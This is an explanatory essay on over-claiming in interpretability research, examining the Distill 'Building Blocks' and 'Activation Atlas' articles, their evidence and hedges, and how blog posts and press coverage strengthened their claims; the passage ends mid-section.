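# Over-claiming in interpretability research: the uses proposed for visualisation methods and the evidence behind them

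## What does an interpretability paper claim, and when does it claim too much?

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. It mostly studies neural networks, the models behind current image recognisers and chatbots. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, and nobody writes down what they are for. Researchers try to work that out afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how early work on an image network, in 2014, found that the first layers picked out edges and deeper layers picked out more complex patterns. Ten years later, researchers were extracting features from language models with billions of parameters.

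Many papers in the field also suggest uses for their methods, such as finding a model's faults or auditing it before release. Two articles in the online journal Distill, from 2018 and 2019, presented new visualisations along with suggestions of this kind. A paper over-claims when it states a result or proposed use more strongly or broadly than the evidence supports, or implies that it will be achieved sooner. To judge whether a paper over-claims, a reader has to know what its methods produce and which of its statements rest on that output.

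### What the methods produce

An image network takes in a picture as a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer is a function that turns the list it receives into a new one. If a₀ is the picture, then a₁ = f₁(a₀), a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on up to the last list, which is the output, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Each position in a layer's list is a unit, and the number there for a given input is the unit's activation. A layer's activations form a vector. Language models have the same basic structure but take in pieces of text instead of pixels.

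Feature visualisation makes a picture of what excites a unit. A program typically starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The resulting synthetic image can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell the case of a unit that responds to television static. Optimisation may produce a plain grey square for this unit, which looks nothing like the images that excite it most.

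Attribution estimates how much each part of the input, or each unit inside the network, contributed to one particular output. A common method for images computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. Displaying these estimates over the image as a heat map produces a saliency map, which might highlight a cat's ears.

Single units are hard to study because many of them respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers built the sparse autoencoder to address this problem. They train this second network to represent a layer's activations with a few active features from a large learned set, and to reconstruct the activations from those few. The features have no names until a person or a language model labels them after looking at the texts or images on which each one is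 active.

### Four kinds of claim

A paper can make four kinds of claim about a feature visualisation, and the picture itself supports only the first. The first is an observation, such as "this picture excites the unit". The second is an interpretation, such as "the unit detects ears". The third is a demonstrated use, such as "people used the picture to find the fault". The fourth is a proposed use, which the paper suggests but doesn't show, such as "auditors could rely on the picture".

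An observation needs a measurement and an honest account of how the examples were chosen. Papers often omit this account. Barez and colleagues complain that papers report results on selected examples and leave out failures and coverage, so a reader who sees six striking units cannot tell whether the thousands of others are similar.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering a network into decomposing it, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions, which are hypotheses until that last step. The evidence needed for validation depends on what the description claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If the activations in one layer predict refusal, a researcher may write that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes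 refusal, since something in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the rate of refusal, that supports a causal effect under the tested conditions. It does not establish that this is the only mechanism of refusal, or that it would hold up against a new method of getting round the model's safeguards. Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem. Training yields one sparse way to reconstruct the activations, but Joshi and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the features are the only such set, or match human concepts.

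One group found a unit in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and the "sentiment neuron" became an influential result. Leavitt and Morcos recount that when another group later removed the unit, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely declined. The unit did track sentiment, but the natural conclusion that the network relied on it to detect sentiment was mostly wrong.

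*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking such readings by running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, to see whether the trained network stands out. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently meaningful brain activity using the standard analysis. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained version of BERT, a language model, with random weights. Using the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier could still tell positive from negative with some success.

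Demonstrating that a tool is useful requires people, a task and a comparison. Barez and colleagues define "debugging utility" as the probability that people fix an error with the explanation minus the probability that they fix it without. When a tool's inventors describe using it to find a fault, they show that it can play a part in finding a fault. But they knew the tool unusually well, and without a comparison, they might have found the fault anyway.

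*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) rates proposed uses on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action, and validation is how far anyone has tested it. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Orgad and colleagues do not treat this as a fault in exploratory work. They cite a description of certain layers as a memory that looks up values by key, which recommended no specific action but later helped inspire methods for editing what a model has stored. A paper that proposes a use needs only to give some reason to expect success and say plainly that nobody has tried it. A claim that people can rely on a method needs much more evidence. An auditor who relies on a method also acts when it finds nothing, so somebody must have measured how often it misses something.

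*Rigor in AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI research in general, between descriptive claims (the system solves the task accurately) and prescriptive ones (the system should replace people). It criticises discussions of rigour for often treating the step from results to claims as self-evident.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation

Testing a use on real people is slow and expensive, so researchers often settle for cheaper tests. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard account of what they may conclude from these tests, and sorts evaluations into three levels.

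Application-grounded evaluation tests a method with real users doing the real task. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, the experimenters measure how well doctors diagnose patients using the method. A shortened version of the task still counts if the experts themselves perform it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the method compared with a demanding baseline, namely how much explanations from other humans would have helped.

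Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. The volunteers might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Choosing between explanations measures which one people like, and people can like a misleading explanation. The simulation tests are harder to pass with an explanation that is merely appealing.

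In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher scores the method on a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as sparsity, without involving other people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, but they also accept it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". If a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from fewer active features, that supports a claim of improvement on a formal measure, but not yet a claim that anyone understands the model better, because Doshi-Velez and Kim list which proxies predict success on which real tasks as an open problem. Even a good result with real users may not carry over to other users. They suggest that the explanation people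 need depends on their expertise and how much time they have, so a display that helps a scientist with days to study it may not help a clinician at a bedside.

### Strength, scope and time

Over-claiming usually means overstating the effectiveness of one's own methods or ideas, as Bowman (2021) notes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. (Under-claiming, Bowman's main subject, means stating an ability or result too weakly.) *RIGOURATE* (2026), which presents a system for scoring exaggeration in machine-learning papers, considers whether a claim is proportionate to the evidence in the same paper. That is the useful test, and a claim can fail it in more than one way.

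A paper claims too much when it uses "computes" where the evidence supports only "predicts", or "ensures" where the evidence supports only "helped". *Determining the Credibility of Science Communication* (2021), a paper on how popular articles report research, describes two forms of exaggeration: overstated causal conclusions and advice with no scientific basis.

The scope of a claim is where and for whom the result holds. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, give the example of a "dermatologist-level" classifier of skin cancer. The classifier made few errors on test images drawn from the same source as its training images. Dermatologists have to deal with any patient who comes to them, so calling the classifier "dermatologist-level" equates two different tasks.

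Papers can also claim too much by presenting a future use as a current one. This error is easier to miss because it can come down to a single verb. A paper might say that a method "enables auditors to" do something that may need years of further work. Sharkey and colleagues avoid this by listing monitoring for dangerous behaviour and prediction in unseen situations as goals of their field, and then writing that the field still has considerable distance to cover before it makes satisfactory progress toward most of its goals.

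Over-claiming does not depend on motive, since it can happen, in Bowman's words, "whether intentional or not". It differs from honest error. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training networks, contained a proof that later work showed to be incorrect. Lipton and Steinhardt have other complaints about that theorem, but the mistake in the proof is an ordinary one, because a proof is the right kind of support for a theorem even though this one failed. Whether a claim turns out to be true does not determine whether it was an over-claim.

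Speculation is harmless so long as readers can recognise it. The paper that introduced dropout, a training technique, speculates at length about a likeness to sexual reproduction, but keeps all of it in a section headed "Motivation". Lipton and Steinhardt contrast this with the paper on batch normalisation, which explained that technique's success by a reduction in "internal covariate shift" without saying how to measure the shift. A later paper presented the idea as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise their own work. Steinhardt had once written, without experimental support, that data with many dimensions give an attacker more room, and the two admit they were reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative.

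### One finding at four strengths

Take an invented case. A team trains a classifier on photographs of pets and studies one unit, number 88. Feature visualisation gives an image full of pointed, furry shapes. Of the 50 photographs that excite the unit most, 41 show an animal's ears. The team stops there and writes one of these sentences:

1. "The optimised image for unit 88 shows pointed, furry shapes, and 41 of the 50 photographs that excite it most show ears."
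2. "Unit 88 may respond to ears; we have not tested this further, or whether the classifier depends on the unit."

*Here the wording passes the evidence.*

3. "Unit 88 detects ears, and the classifier uses it to recognise cats."
4. "With feature visualisation, auditors can check what an image classifier relies on before its release."

"May respond to ears" is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is rather thin because most photographs of pets show ears. If 80% of the whole collection does, then 50 photographs picked at random will contain about 40 with ears, so a count of 41 doesn't support the hypothesis. The team could estimate the real percentage by counting the photographs with ears in a random sample.

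The claim that the unit "detects" ears would need a test on photographs with and without ears, to see whether the unit stays inactive when there are none. The claim that the classifier "uses" the unit needs an intervention in which the team switches the unit off and measures how well the classifier still recognises cats. The necessity score of Barez and colleagues is one minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 45% would give 0.5. The team would then have to switch off random other units for comparison and check that the damage was specific to cats. Leavitt and Morcos, who rewrite a hypothesis of their own at four strengths, would add a rival explanation, which is that the network may encode ears in a combination of units. If it does, switching off that combination should do more damage than switching off unit 88.

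The sentence about auditors is too strong, because no auditor has tried the method; too broad, because it goes from one unit in one pet classifier to image classifiers in general; and too early, because "can" presents a possible future use as a current one. To support it, the team would need to plant faults in a range of classifiers, have one group of auditors look for them with the pictures and another without, and count the faults each group missed. Without that evidence, the team could still propose the use by writing, "If units like this one turn out to drive the classifier's decisions, such pictures might help an auditor to look for shortcuts, but nobody has tried."

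## What did the Distill articles of 2018 and 2019 promise, and what had they shown?

Distill published the two articles on 6 March 2018 and 6 March 2019, and four people worked on both. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined existing methods into interactive displays of how a network classifies a single image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mapped a network's activations from a million images. Both articles studied GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which won an image-classification contest in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "Labrador retriever" and "fireboat".

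### Displays for a single image

GoogLeNet applies the same detectors, called channels, at every position in a picture, so each layer's activations form a block with three dimensions: two for the position and one for the channel. A single number in the block might be the response of channel 97 in the top left corner, which a human reader can't interpret.

Olah and colleagues replace each channel's number with its feature visualisation. For any position in the photograph, they sort the channels by activation strength and show a row of small pictures, some of which resemble a floppy ear or a dog's snout. They call this pairing of channels with pictures a semantic dictionary. They prefer pictures to words because a word loses detail. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to respond to slightly different lengths and degrees of droopiness. Olah and colleagues also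 make one picture for the whole activation vector at each position and arrange these pictures in a grid, with larger pictures where the activations are stronger.

The grid shows what the network responds to, but not which responses affect its answer. For that the authors use attribution. Let h be the activations at one position, and let logit_c be the network's raw score for class c, before the network turns its scores into probabilities. Then:

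attribution of h to class c = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The second term is the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes as each activation rises. The dot means multiplying each activation by its own rate and adding the products. Suppose a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 3, and each extra unit raises the Labrador score by 0.5. The detector contributes 1.5. If a water detector has an activation of 2 and each extra unit lowers the score by 0.25, it contributes −0.5, and the two together contribute 1.

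This formula treats everything between the chosen layer and the output as linear. That is correct for GoogLeNet's last layer before the scores, but for earlier layers it is an approximation that can fail. Suppose a network's score is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a is an ear detector and b a snout detector, so that either is enough for a full score. When both are at 1, a slight change in one of them doesn't affect the score, so both get an attribution of zero, even though switching both off would take the score from 1 to 0.

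A reader who has both pictures and attributions still faces hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of activations. Olah and colleagues reduce these with non-negative matrix factorisation. They write the activations as a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximate it as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries, A ≈ WH. Each row of H is a group of channels that tend to be active together, and the matching column of W shows where in the photograph that group is active. The reader then inspects a few groups. These groups fit only the photograph they were computed from, so each new photograph needs new ones.

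### A map from a million images

Carter and colleagues wanted a view of the network that did not depend on one photograph. They made an atlas for a given layer as follows:

1. They ran a million images from ImageNet, the labelled collection on which GoogLeNet had trained, through the network as far as that layer.
2. From each image they took the activation vector at one random position away from the edges, which gave a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers each.
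3. A program called UMAP placed the vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors near each other.
4. They laid a grid over the map and averaged all the vectors that fell within each cell.
5. For each average, they made a synthetic image that produces a similar activation vector.
6. They labelled each cell with the class that its vectors supported most, using the average of their attributions.

*Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook from notebook.community for reproducing the method, contains a smaller example. It divides 100,000 vectors of 512 numbers each among the cells of a 20-by-20 grid, an average of 250 per cell, and leaves out any cell with ten or fewer.

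The fifth step measures how well an image matches the average vector v. The usual measure is the dot product h · v, where h is the vector that the image produces in the layer. An image can score well on this if h is long but points only roughly in the direction of v. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With the fourth power, which the notebook uses, a vector 60 degrees from v keeps a sixteenth of its score, because the cosine of 60 degrees is a half.

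Animal heads lie at the top left of the atlas for a middle layer. Fur lies below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which shades into beaches and open water. Text lies on the other side, with people above it. The authors also trace paths across the map, for instance from one piece of fruit to many. They warn that they drew these paths on the flat map and don't know how they run through the original 512 dimensions.

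An average can also be misleading. If half the vectors in a cell have one feature active and half have another, the average has both features at half strength, a combination that no photograph may ever have produced. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that their grid does not guarantee averages close to real activations, whereas a standard clustering method would. They tried several such methods and found the pictures "subjectively worse and less interpretable". The grid also let readers zoom in. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a display, but a picture that looks better does not necessarily represent the network more accurately, and they left the choice between the techniques as an open question.

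### The baseball and the whale

The atlas article has one quantitative test. To compare two similar classes, Carter and colleagues made smaller maps using only activations that contributed strongly to either class. They placed each picture further left or right according to which class its activations supported more.

On the map for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", one picture on the scuba side looked round, shiny and metallic, and its strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". The researchers concluded that the network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. On the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", a picture on the shark side seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball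 changed it to "baseball". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan pushed the label towards "wok", but the effect was weaker.

They then checked whether these were lucky examples. For each pair of classes, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the starting class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they used the best of the four corners and the most effective size. They also pasted in patches of random noise to test whether any patch would work simply by covering part of the whale.

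This is good evidence that the patches work on GoogLeNet, at least on images from its own training set. The noise control rules out covering part of the image as the explanation, but it doesn't show how often some other object, picked without the atlas, would have worked as well as the baseball. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a more demanding control in *Adversarial Patch*. They trained synthetic patches to make networks classify almost any picture as a toaster, and compared them with a photograph of a real toaster, which did relatively poorly. The equivalent control for the whale would be to paste in a picture of a shark.

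Carter and colleagues cite those synthetic patches and call them "far more effective" than their own. A program optimises each synthetic patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so it works on pictures of any class, while the baseball works on a whale that the network could already mistake for a shark. They value their own patches because people thought of them after studying the network. They add that not every comparison yields a patch, that some pictures in the maps suggest patches with no effect, and that they tried only one model. They think a different method would probably be better for finding such patches systematically.

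Later work found such patches for a network other than GoogLeNet. For *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) wrote a program that searches a large collection of natural images for patches that change a label. They tested it on ResNet18 with all nine successful cases they knew of from earlier ImageNet research, three of them from the atlas article. The program found working patches for all nine, and in most cases they resembled the ones people had found. But Casper and colleagues describe the earlier cases as simple proofs of concept that needed human interpretation, trial and error. And when they tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines, only 1 of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half the images. They could not tell whether their program was at fault or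 whether natural patches rarely work between unrelated classes.

It is unclear how much the atlas itself contributed. The authors report that it revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them". Few people would think of using a baseball to turn a whale into a shark, so that patch is hard to explain without the atlas, but noodles for a wok are easier to guess. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), an earlier paper with Casper as first author, found no evidence that similar pictures, made by feature visualisation, could suggest a useful patch for changing an Indian elephant into an African one. This one case, with two very similar classes, shows only that the approach can fail.

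The patch test shows that adding a baseball to the image raises the shark score, but not that the effect runs through a single detector for both stitching and teeth. The team could have tested this by switching off the combination of units that forms the detector and checking whether the baseball still raised the score. They wrote that the detector "seems to be" playing two roles, which is about as much as the evidence supported.

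### What the authors proposed

Apart from the patches, nearly all the uses the two articles proposed were ideas for later work. They appear below with their original hedges.

| Proposed use | Article | Hedge, in the authors' words | Evidence in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing which training images shaped a hidden feature | 2018 | "we can now imagine interfaces" | A design; other researchers had done this for the final output |
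| Letting people give feedback on a model's reasons during training | 2018 | "could be a powerful solution"; "might allow us" | None |
| Comparing models, or one model at several stages of training | 2018 | "Another exciting possibility" | None of their own; they cite early work by others |
| Human oversight, and fair and safe AI systems | 2018 | "if we succeed" | None |
| Finding places where a model goes wrong | 2019 | None ("can surface places") | The patch test, by the authors, on one network |
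| Building confidence in a model | 2019 | None ("can help us build confidence") | A worked example, the class "fireboat" |
| Giving rich feedback to people who design networks | 2019 | "we hope" | None; the authors call present atlases "inadequate" |
| Comparing models | 2019 | "we will explore" | None; atlases of two models are not comparable |
| Painting with concepts such as "tree" in place of colours | 2019 | "we can imagine a tool" | Image-making tools by others |
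| Manipulating artistic style | 2019 | "We speculate"; "could be helpful" | Style-transfer programs by others |
| Searching large image collections | 2019 | "We could also use these atlases" | None |
| Summarising a dataset | 2019 | None in general; "could" for an unknown dataset | Atlases of the network's own training images |
| Similar maps for audio and text models | 2019 | "the possibility of developing similar techniques" | None |

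The painting tool is the most fully described of these proposals. A person would pick cells from an atlas and arrange them in a grid, perhaps with "tree" on the left and "water" below, and a program would optimise an image whose activations matched the arrangement. The proposal had some basis, because researchers had already produced images from classification networks by optimisation, but the team does not report building the tool.

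The proposal about feedback in training could bring the largest benefits. Ordinary human feedback rewards a model for its outputs, and a person may miss a bias spread thinly across thousands of answers, or a bad way of deciding that happens to do no harm in training. Olah and colleagues suggest that people could also rate how the model reached its answer, as shown in a display. They also warn that training would push the model to look good in the display, and that it might learn to do so without deciding any better.

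The article offers a little more on dataset summaries than the table can show. All the people in the atlas had a similar skin colour, and Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were the reason. A summary should bring out this kind of pattern, but they did not check their suspicion by counting the people in the photographs.

### The authors' cautions

Olah and colleagues write near the start that "Our interfaces are speculative", and near the end they devote a section to whether readers should trust the interfaces. They raise two doubts. One is whether a unit means the same thing from one image to the next. In earlier work they had inspected images that activated GoogLeNet's units to different degrees and had generated varied visualisations for single units. Many units seemed to match recognisable ideas, but others responded to a mixture, such as cats and cars. They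 had picked GoogLeNet because its units "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and they didn't yet know why.

Olah and colleagues also have doubts about attribution. They cite research that had found many attribution methods unreliable, and they accept that the result can depend on the path by which one accounts for a score. In the invented network above, where either ears or a snout is enough, whichever detector one switches on first gets all the credit. They nevertheless believe that this is not a dominating concern for their displays. For neighbouring layers, their reason is that the relation between the layers is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they say that in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output is more consistent than attribution to pixels, but they give no measurements.

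They also want displays that do not lead people to wrong conclusions about the model, which a display might do even if all its information is correct. They concede that their own displays have room to improve.

Carter and colleagues' list of limitations is longer and more technical. An atlas contains only activations that occurred in the sample. It hides how units combine, so it helps little in thinking about new combinations. Similar features land in unrelated places on the maps of two layers. The result depends on the mapping program's settings and the size of the grid, and a poor choice of grid can average away an important feature. Carter and colleagues also state that they "cherry-picked" their close-up comparison of "fireboat" with "streetcar", and they let readers explore the rest.

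The most important admission in "Activation Atlas" concerns research itself. The paper expresses the hope that people who design networks will one day get detailed feedback on what each layer does, instead of a single figure showing whether performance went up or down. But it calls present atlases "inadequate to really help researchers iterate on models". It is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. The conclusion thus reports, in the same passage as the hopes, that the method fails at something its most likely users would want from it.

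### No test on users

Neither article reports an experiment in which anyone outside the team used a display. Neither sets a task, includes a group working without the display, or counts right and wrong conclusions. By the standard Doshi-Velez and Kim published in 2017, both articles therefore lack evidence that the displays help people.

The Distill authors had no earlier result to rely on either. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no study that had measured whether feature visualisations improve people's understanding of activations inside a network. Such an experiment was possible in 2018, though, since Leavitt and Morcos describe one from 2017 in which people used saliency maps to try to predict a model's answers.

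Leavitt and Morcos also list the 2018 article among work whose claims rest solely on visualisation or qualitative properties. That description is fair, since even the article's checks on the meaning of units consisted of looking at more images. The atlas article is not on their list and would not fit the description, because its patch test measured how often a prediction drawn from the pictures came true.

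### Which statements go beyond the evidence?

Most of the article's proposals for the future do not over-claim. It presents painting, style and audio as things to imagine, and for the first two it cites related tools that already worked as a reason to expect success. It qualifies the proposal about feedback with "could" and "might" and describes how it could go wrong. The sentence about oversight is also weaker than it sounds, because it claims only that displays would help with oversight if researchers could make them powerful and trustworthy, which few people would deny. The article does not estimate how likely researchers are to build such displays, or how soon.

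The proposal for image search is harder to defend, because "We could also use these atlases" can mean that the option is open today. The argument for it also rests on the unhedged claim that the hidden layers are "a language optimized for the sole purpose of representing visual concepts". Training optimised GoogLeNet to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and the baseball example shows that this is a different goal. A search that started from the picture of a shark's mouth might well return baseballs.

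Activation Atlas claims that atlases "can be used to summarize large numbers of images". This is acceptable in a weak sense, because the paper summarises a million of them. It does not compare an atlas with a simpler summary, such as a page of randomly chosen photographs, so it is unclear how good the summary is. The paper also does not try a dataset unlike ImageNet, where the network may lack features for whatever is distinctive about the images.

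Olah and colleagues write that their building blocks "can be applied to neural networks in other domains". This is plausible for the computation, since a program can calculate gradients and groups for many kinds of network, but it goes too far if it means that the displays would be as readable elsewhere. They demonstrate the displays on one image network, chosen because its units seemed unusually easy to interpret. Their opening example has a similar problem. They promise to show how detecting floppy ears "influences" the Labrador classification, but they show an attribution, which estimates that influence, and they did not switch the detectors off to confirm it.

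The clearest over-claims are about what the displays already do for people. Olah and colleagues say that their groups of units make it "less tedious for users to understand the behavior of the network", but no users had tried them. They also say their scheme for classifying displays makes it possible to evaluate whether a display meets its goals. The scheme helps designers list alternatives, but the article contains no such evaluation. Carter and colleagues call the atlas a "human-interpretable overview", although only its makers were known to have interpreted it.

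Carter and colleagues claim that understanding how GoogLeNet builds up the class "fireboat" can reveal places where a model isn't doing what people want, and that it can help to build confidence in models. The patches support the first claim, at least for expert users and one network, but nothing in the article supports the second. Someone who studies the map for "fireboat" and finds windows, cranes and water may well become more confident in the model. Whether they should depends on how often the map of a faulty class looks just as sensible, which the article did not measure.

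## How does a possible use come to be read as a coming tool?

Google and OpenAI, whose researchers wrote the atlas article, each announced it in a blog post, and the press reported it the same day. Comparing these texts with the article shows which cautions they omit and which claims they strengthen.

### The authors' own announcements

Shan Carter, the article's lead author, wrote Google's post of 6 March 2019, which shares the title *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. He explains how to build an atlas and shows a baseball patch switching the label of "a particular image" from "grey whale" to "great white shark". He doesn't give the success rate of such patches, which failed on about 3 in 5 images in the main test. He also omits all the limitations the article lists and the comparison with patches of random noise.

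But Carter also leaves out most of the promises, including painting with concepts and searching image collections. He ends with "We hope that activation atlases will be a useful tool" and links to code that readers can run. Someone who read only this post might overrate the patches, but would have little reason to expect a finished product for auditing models.

Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert make a bolder case in OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*. They argue that people's poor understanding of networks makes it hard to audit them and, where the stakes are high, to ensure their safety. They write that with atlases, "humans can discover unanticipated issues in neural networks". The article supports this only for its own authors and one network, which the post does not name.

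Olah and Schubert do give success rates. Adding noodles fools the model 45% of the time, which is close to the article's average, and some other patches succeed "as often as 93% of the time". The 93% is a maximum, and the post does not give the average for all the patches. They also describe their patches as similar to synthetic adversarial patches, "but based on human understanding", and leave out the article's statement that the synthetic ones work far better.

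The post also brings in bias, which is not among the uses the article proposed. Olah and Schubert point out that the noodle error has the same structure as some fairness errors, because the model relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. The analogy is reasonable, but their evidence was about how a model recognises woks. The press discussed bias at much greater length. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases* opens with reports of racial and gender bias in image recognition and later calls the atlas "certainly a timely contribution". A report by the technology news site The Verge, reprinted in gotcha!'s *A new tool from Google and OpenAI lets us better see*, quotes an outside researcher who expected such work to help remove bias in the future.

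### What the press kept and dropped

| | Article | Google's post | OpenAI's post | The Verge | VentureBeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often patches worked | About 2 in 5 images; 1 in 2 with the best placement | Not given | 45% for noodles; up to 93% for others | Not given | Both averages |
| Comparison with random noise | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Warning that some comparisons yield no patch | Yes | No | No | No | No |
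| Limitations of atlases | Long list | None | None | None | None |
| "Inadequate" for helping researchers improve models | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Why the patches work | "seems to be" | "hints at a shortcut" | "seems like" | "figured out the reason" | "exposes both the flaws and their causes" |
| Painting, style and image search | Proposed, mostly with hedges | No | No | No | No |
| Usefulness | "can surface places" where a model goes wrong | "We hope" | "can discover unanticipated issues" | "incredibly useful" (outside researcher) | "the researchers' hope" |

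Both companies' posts explained the patches tentatively, but the two news reports presented the explanation as fact. The article, for instance, only suggested that the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. The Verge reported that the team had worked out the reason and that the network borrowed the locomotive data "to save time".

Journalists also added cautions and missing figures. The Verge called the work "not necessarily a huge breakthrough", a judgement that appears in neither company's post. It also quoted Olah, who compared the atlas to a microscope but said this was only what the team was aspiring towards. VentureBeat printed both average success rates, which neither company had given. But it misreported one experiment, saying the researchers had pasted a locomotive into a photograph of a scuba diver, when the photograph showed a snorkeller.

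### Hedges lost in summary

The loss of hedges is the easiest cause to document, because anyone can compare the sentences. Olah and Schubert wrote that the atlases "seem to strongly suggest" that activations can be meaningful to humans. An item on the website Neurohive, also headed *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, listed among the final conclusions that activations "can be in fact meaningful to humans" and added that atlases had "proved" they could give much more insight into what a network learns.

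A museum text about the atlas omits a limitation stated in the atlas article. The Verge had written that the method reveals which shapes and patterns algorithms recognise and how they combine these to identify objects. The museum text, from the arts institution Ars Electronica, uses almost the same words and concludes that "the operating principle of individual algorithms can be observed". The atlas article is partly responsible for this reading, because it gives the formula "Windows + crane + water" for a fireboat. But it also lists among its limitations that an atlas hides how units combine.

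Summaries can also weaken a claim. OpenAI's post says that a better understanding of AI systems "will let us" identify weaknesses. Finadium, a finance trade site, repeated the post almost word for word but changed "will let us" to "is expected to".

The table also shows that a summariser can produce a text far more confident than the original by accurately copying only its most important claim. The article hedged its proposals for painting and style most heavily, and all four later texts left those proposals out. They kept the claim that atlases can reveal faults in a model, which the article never hedged. For the atlas, the loss of hedges and limitations is documented, but its effect on readers is an inference, because the texts don't show what people concluded from them.

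### Chosen examples and missing baselines

Examples that work make better stories. Carter chose the baseball for Google's post, and Olah and Schubert chose the noodles. In The Verge, Carter recalls wondering whether a picture of a locomotive would turn a snorkeller into a scuba diver: "And lo and behold it does." All three examples are real, but a single success is weak evidence of how often a patch works. If a patch worked on only 1 photograph in 100, a test on 1,000 photographs would still produce about 10 striking pictures.

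Google's post shows class atlases for a red fox, a tile roof, an ibex and an artichoke. All four are easy to recognise, and Carter does not explain how he chose them. This is normal in a short announcement, but readers can't tell from the post how many of the 1,000 classes look as clear. The article guards against this by reporting averages and letting readers explore other classes.

The comparison with random noise is also missing from all four later texts. The more important baseline, a group of people looking for faults without an atlas, was missing from the start. Olah gives The Verge a reason to expect atlases to win such a comparison. Ordinary tests can find only the faults that somebody has thought to test for, while an atlas may reveal "unknown-unknown problems". The baseball patch makes this plausible. Readers may have accepted this argument in place of a measurement, but the coverage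 gives no way to check whether they did.

### The word "tool"

Carter and colleagues usually call the atlas a technique in the article. They mostly keep the word "tool" for things that somebody might build with it, as in "we can imagine a tool". In Google's post, Carter hopes that atlases "will be a useful tool". The Verge calls the atlas "A new tool from Google and OpenAI" in its headline. The newsletter Dynamically Typed calls it an "exciting new neural network visualization tool" in *OpenAI and Google's activation atlases*. The title of a Towards AI blog post, *Activation Atlases is a Machine Learning Interpretability Model*, continues with "Used by Google and OpenAI". The two companies made the atlas, but neither company's post mentions anyone there using it in their work.

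The word "tool" can mean software that a person can run or, in ordinary speech, something that does a job. The atlas was already a tool in the first sense on the day of the announcement, because working code was available. But a reader who sees "new tool" may assume the second sense too, without noticing that no one has tested whether the atlas does the job.

University press offices and journalists have used similar language for other methods. Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images* (2023) describes an approach that "can be used to help create better, safer and more robust" AI systems. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reports that a later OpenAI paper has "implications for reducing bias and errors". The papers may support such phrases, but the phrases are common enough that readers meet them whether or not anyone has tested the use.

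### Do pictures persuade by themselves?

People might trust claims about an atlas just because it is an attractive picture. The best-known evidence for such an effect concerns pictures of brain scans. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) ran three experiments with American students.

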